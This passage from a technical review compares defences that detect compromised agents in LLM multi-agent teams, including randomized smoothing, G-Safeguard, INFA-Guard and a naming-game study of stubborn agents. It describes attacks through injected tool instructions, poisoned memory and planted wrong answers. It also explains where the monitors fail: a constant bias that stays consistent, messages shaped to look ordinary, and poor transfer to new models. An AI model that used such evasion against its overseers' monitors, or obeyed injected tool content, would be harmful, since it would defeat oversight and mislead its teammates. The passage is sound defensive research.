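A node can also test a neighbour by questioning it repeatedly. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an agent checks a neighbour's reported position by having the neighbour's model answer several times, with slightly different random noise added to its inputs each time. If the first few answers vary a lot, the system asks for more. The agent then drops the most extreme answers and uses the mean of the rest. It makes its own decision in the same way.

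This gives a guarantee that does not require a known update rule. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the added noise, $p_A$ the probability of the agent's most likely decision, and $p_B$ that of the next most likely. The most likely decision stays the same if the total error in the received values is smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the limit is $1.28\,\sigma$. Positions in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so noise of 0.05 protects against errors of up to 0.064.

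Repeated questions help detect a model that occasionally invents an answer, because its answers will vary, but they do not reveal a constant bias. Hu and colleagues note that false information would have to stay consistent across the queries to escape detection. A malicious agent can do this with one line of code that adds 0.2 to every answer, which leaves it as consistent as an honest agent.

### Naming the bad agent from its messages

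Several research groups have tried to identify the misbehaving agent and not just limit its influence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, treat this as a classification problem on the communication graph. Their system, also called G-Safeguard, does the following after each round of messages:

1. It converts every agent's replies, and every message on every link, into vectors of numbers that represent the text.
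2. A graph neural network, which updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours and of the links between them, gives every agent a probability of being compromised.
3. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it judges to be high-risk.

The researchers train the network on conversations within teams of GPT-4o-mini agents, where the attackers are known. The agents are connected in random graphs, from sparse to complete. The researchers then test the network on chains, trees, stars and random graphs, and on teams built from other models. In the attacks, an attacker is instructed to spread wrong answers to quiz questions, an agent uses a tool that contains malicious instructions, or an agent's memory contains false records.

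Under memory attacks, the system recognised attackers most accurately in teams of Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, better than in the GPT-4o-mini teams that supplied its training data. It was less accurate with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though most results still exceeded 75%. Accuracy was above 80% in teams whose agents play different roles. However, a single accuracy figure does not separate missed attackers from false accusations. If accuracy is calculated over all agents, a detector that never accuses anyone scores 87.5% in a team of eight with one attacker.

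To test how the system scales, Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight agents and applied it to teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful output after three rounds. In the team of 65, this share was 51% without the guard and 12% with it. In the other four teams, it was 23–27% without the guard and 3.5% or less with it.

The guard transferred to new models less reliably than these results suggest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku agents were attacked through tools, the guard increased the share of compromised agents on all four kinds of graph. On the chain, for example, the share after three rounds was 21% without the guard and 29% with it. With DeepSeek-V3 on the chain, the guard had no effect on tool attacks.

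### Attackers and the agents they persuade

G-Safeguard sorts agents into two classes, but an honest agent can start repeating what an attacker told it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call an agent infected if it is not under the attacker's direct control and answered correctly at first but wrongly later. They found that infected agents keep spreading the false claim when the defence deals only with the attackers. After three rounds with such a defence, the share of compromised agents was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than with a defence that covered both groups.

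INFA-Guard therefore estimates two probabilities for each agent, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It also uses the links between agents, since every infected agent must have a neighbour that is an attacker or is infected too. When the detector marks an agent as infected but none of its neighbours as suspicious, the system clears the agent if the nearest known attacker is more than two links away and the estimated probability of infection is not rising. Otherwise it labels the most suspicious neighbour as the source.

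This is the first of these methods to use the graph to work out which agent caused an error, as the banks of observers do. But an honest agent can also change a right answer to a wrong one on its own, and the second rule may then flag an innocent neighbour.

Cutting links, as G-Safeguard does, can split a sparse network. On a chain, one cut separates the agents before the accused agent from those after it. INFA-Guard instead replaces each detected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, and uses a language model to rewrite the infected agents' replies. This keeps the graph intact but makes the team more uniform, and if the detector rates an actual attacker as the least likely, the system copies that attacker.

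Zhou and colleagues compared the two guards on random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the share of agents with wrong or harmful output after three rounds.

| Attack | No guard | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers, academic questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Wrong answers, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
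| Tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard also had lower average rates than G-Safeguard over chains, trees and stars. Without retraining, it reduced the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in teams of 20 and from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50. Under tool attacks on teams of the larger model Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe, which restricts the flow of data between agents, had a rate of 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard. This result, reported by Zhou and colleagues, contradicts their claim that INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every test.

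They do not report identification accuracy, and readers cannot infer it from the table. If a guard replaces an innocent agent with a copy of another innocent agent, the share of wrong answers hardly changes, so these numbers do not reveal false accusations. An operator who wants to repair or exclude the culprit needs to know how often the guard picks the wrong agent.

### Why a chain does not defeat these guards

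G-Safeguard recognises attackers on chains, trees and stars, although their connectivity is only 1, because it is a central monitor that reads every message on every link and so doesn't rely on attackers to relay information. A single agent doing the same job using only the messages it receives would again face the connectivity limit.

These guards lack the update rule and rely instead on labelled examples of attacks. That works as long as new attacks resemble the old ones. The attackers in both studies follow instructions written in advance, and both studies use the same five sets of questions and attacks. Messages shaped to look ordinary to the detector would be a harder test, like the stealthy attacks on the water-treatment plant.

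Some later systems need no examples of attacks. *SAIGuard* (2026) and *PropGuard* (2026), which both use G-Safeguard as a baseline for their own defences, describe two of them. BlindGuard learns only from normal conversations. GUARDIAN trains a neural network to compress and then reconstruct the record of who said what to whom, and flags agents that the network reconstructs badly. The reconstruction error is in effect a residual, but an agent misled by an attacker may raise it as much as the attacker does.

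*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring identification. It compares the detector's verdict on every agent with the true identities of the planted attackers. It also tests unsafe behaviour that arises without an attacker, mostly in teams of four agents on random graphs. The paper proposes training one guard across several operators without sharing their conversations, and in one of its questions it assumes that a guard trained by one operator does not transfer to an operator in a different field. If so, a guard's ability to move from 8 agents to 80 on similar tasks is little evidence that it will work on new kinds of tasks.

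### What the wiring does to large populations

The guards' test teams had at most 80 agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Calling a language model for every interaction would cost too much at that scale, so they use policies that an earlier study extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the probability of each possible word for every state of an agent's memory, which holds its last five interactions.

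The agents play the naming game. Two linked agents each choose one of two words, such as "tall" and "short", and both gain if the words match. No agent has an incentive to make the whole population agree, but the population usually does. The researchers compare a complete network with three sparse ones. In the first sparse network, every agent has exactly four neighbours. The second has a few hubs with up to 100 neighbours, and the third lies between these two.

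With three of the four models, agents took longer to agree in sparse networks, up to 12 times as long. Llama was the exception. For one pair of words, its agents never agreed in the complete network but always did in the two sparse networks without large hubs. This advantage disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the links before every interaction, so it depends on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

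The wiring can also determine which word the agents settle on. With GPT-4o's policy and 100,000 agents, the agents always settled on "she" in a complete network and "he" in the network with four neighbours per agent. A monitor trained on healthy outcomes from one network could therefore raise a false alarm on another.

To measure vulnerability, Passaro and colleagues start from a population of 10,000 that has already settled on one word, and turn some agents into stubborn ones that always say the other. They look for the smallest share of stubborn agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. These are the medians over all models and word pairs:

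| Network | Stubborn agents at the hubs | At random nodes | At the nodes with fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|
| With large hubs | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly equal numbers of links | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

A single stubborn node was enough in the averaging network, regardless of its position. The naming game requires many stubborn agents, and how many depends heavily on where they are. About 260 are enough at the hubs, compared with almost 3,500 at the edges of the network.

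Connectivity does not reflect that the network with hubs is easier to attack at its best-connected nodes. Both networks in the table contain many agents with only four neighbours, so their connectivity is at most 4, and an observer at a node could identify at most one malicious agent in either. The experiment also has hundreds of attackers, far above that limit. The identification theorems cover a few nodes that may do anything, whereas these attackers all do the same simple thing.

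Three of the models were generally easier to overturn in sparse networks. For Phi-4, randomly placed agents had to make up 29% of a complete network to displace the preferred word, but only 13% of a network where each agent had four neighbours. Llama again showed the opposite pattern, with thresholds of 24% and 31%. Tests on one model, or in a group where everyone talks to everyone, may therefore misrepresent how robust another system is.

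A change in convention is not proof of an attack. In 15 of the test conditions, all with Llama, the established word stopped being dominant even with no stubborn agents. In others, between 1 and 32 stubborn agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace it, which is hard to distinguish from none.

Passaro and colleagues do not try to identify the stubborn agents, but in their experiment, unlike the others, the distribution of honest behaviour is known. An observer with the policy table and a log of an agent's memory could check how probable the agent's words would be if it were honest. Suppose that an honest agent whose last five partners all said "tall" answers "short" 5% of the time. The probability that it does so three times in a row in that state is about one in 8,000. In a population of 10,000 agents, about one honest agent would do so by chance, so the observer would have to wait for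 a fourth or fifth case before accusing anyone. Once the convention has flipped, the honest agents also say "short", and the stubborn ones no longer stand out.

The same check would suit a reinforcement-learned policy, but none of these experiments monitors one.
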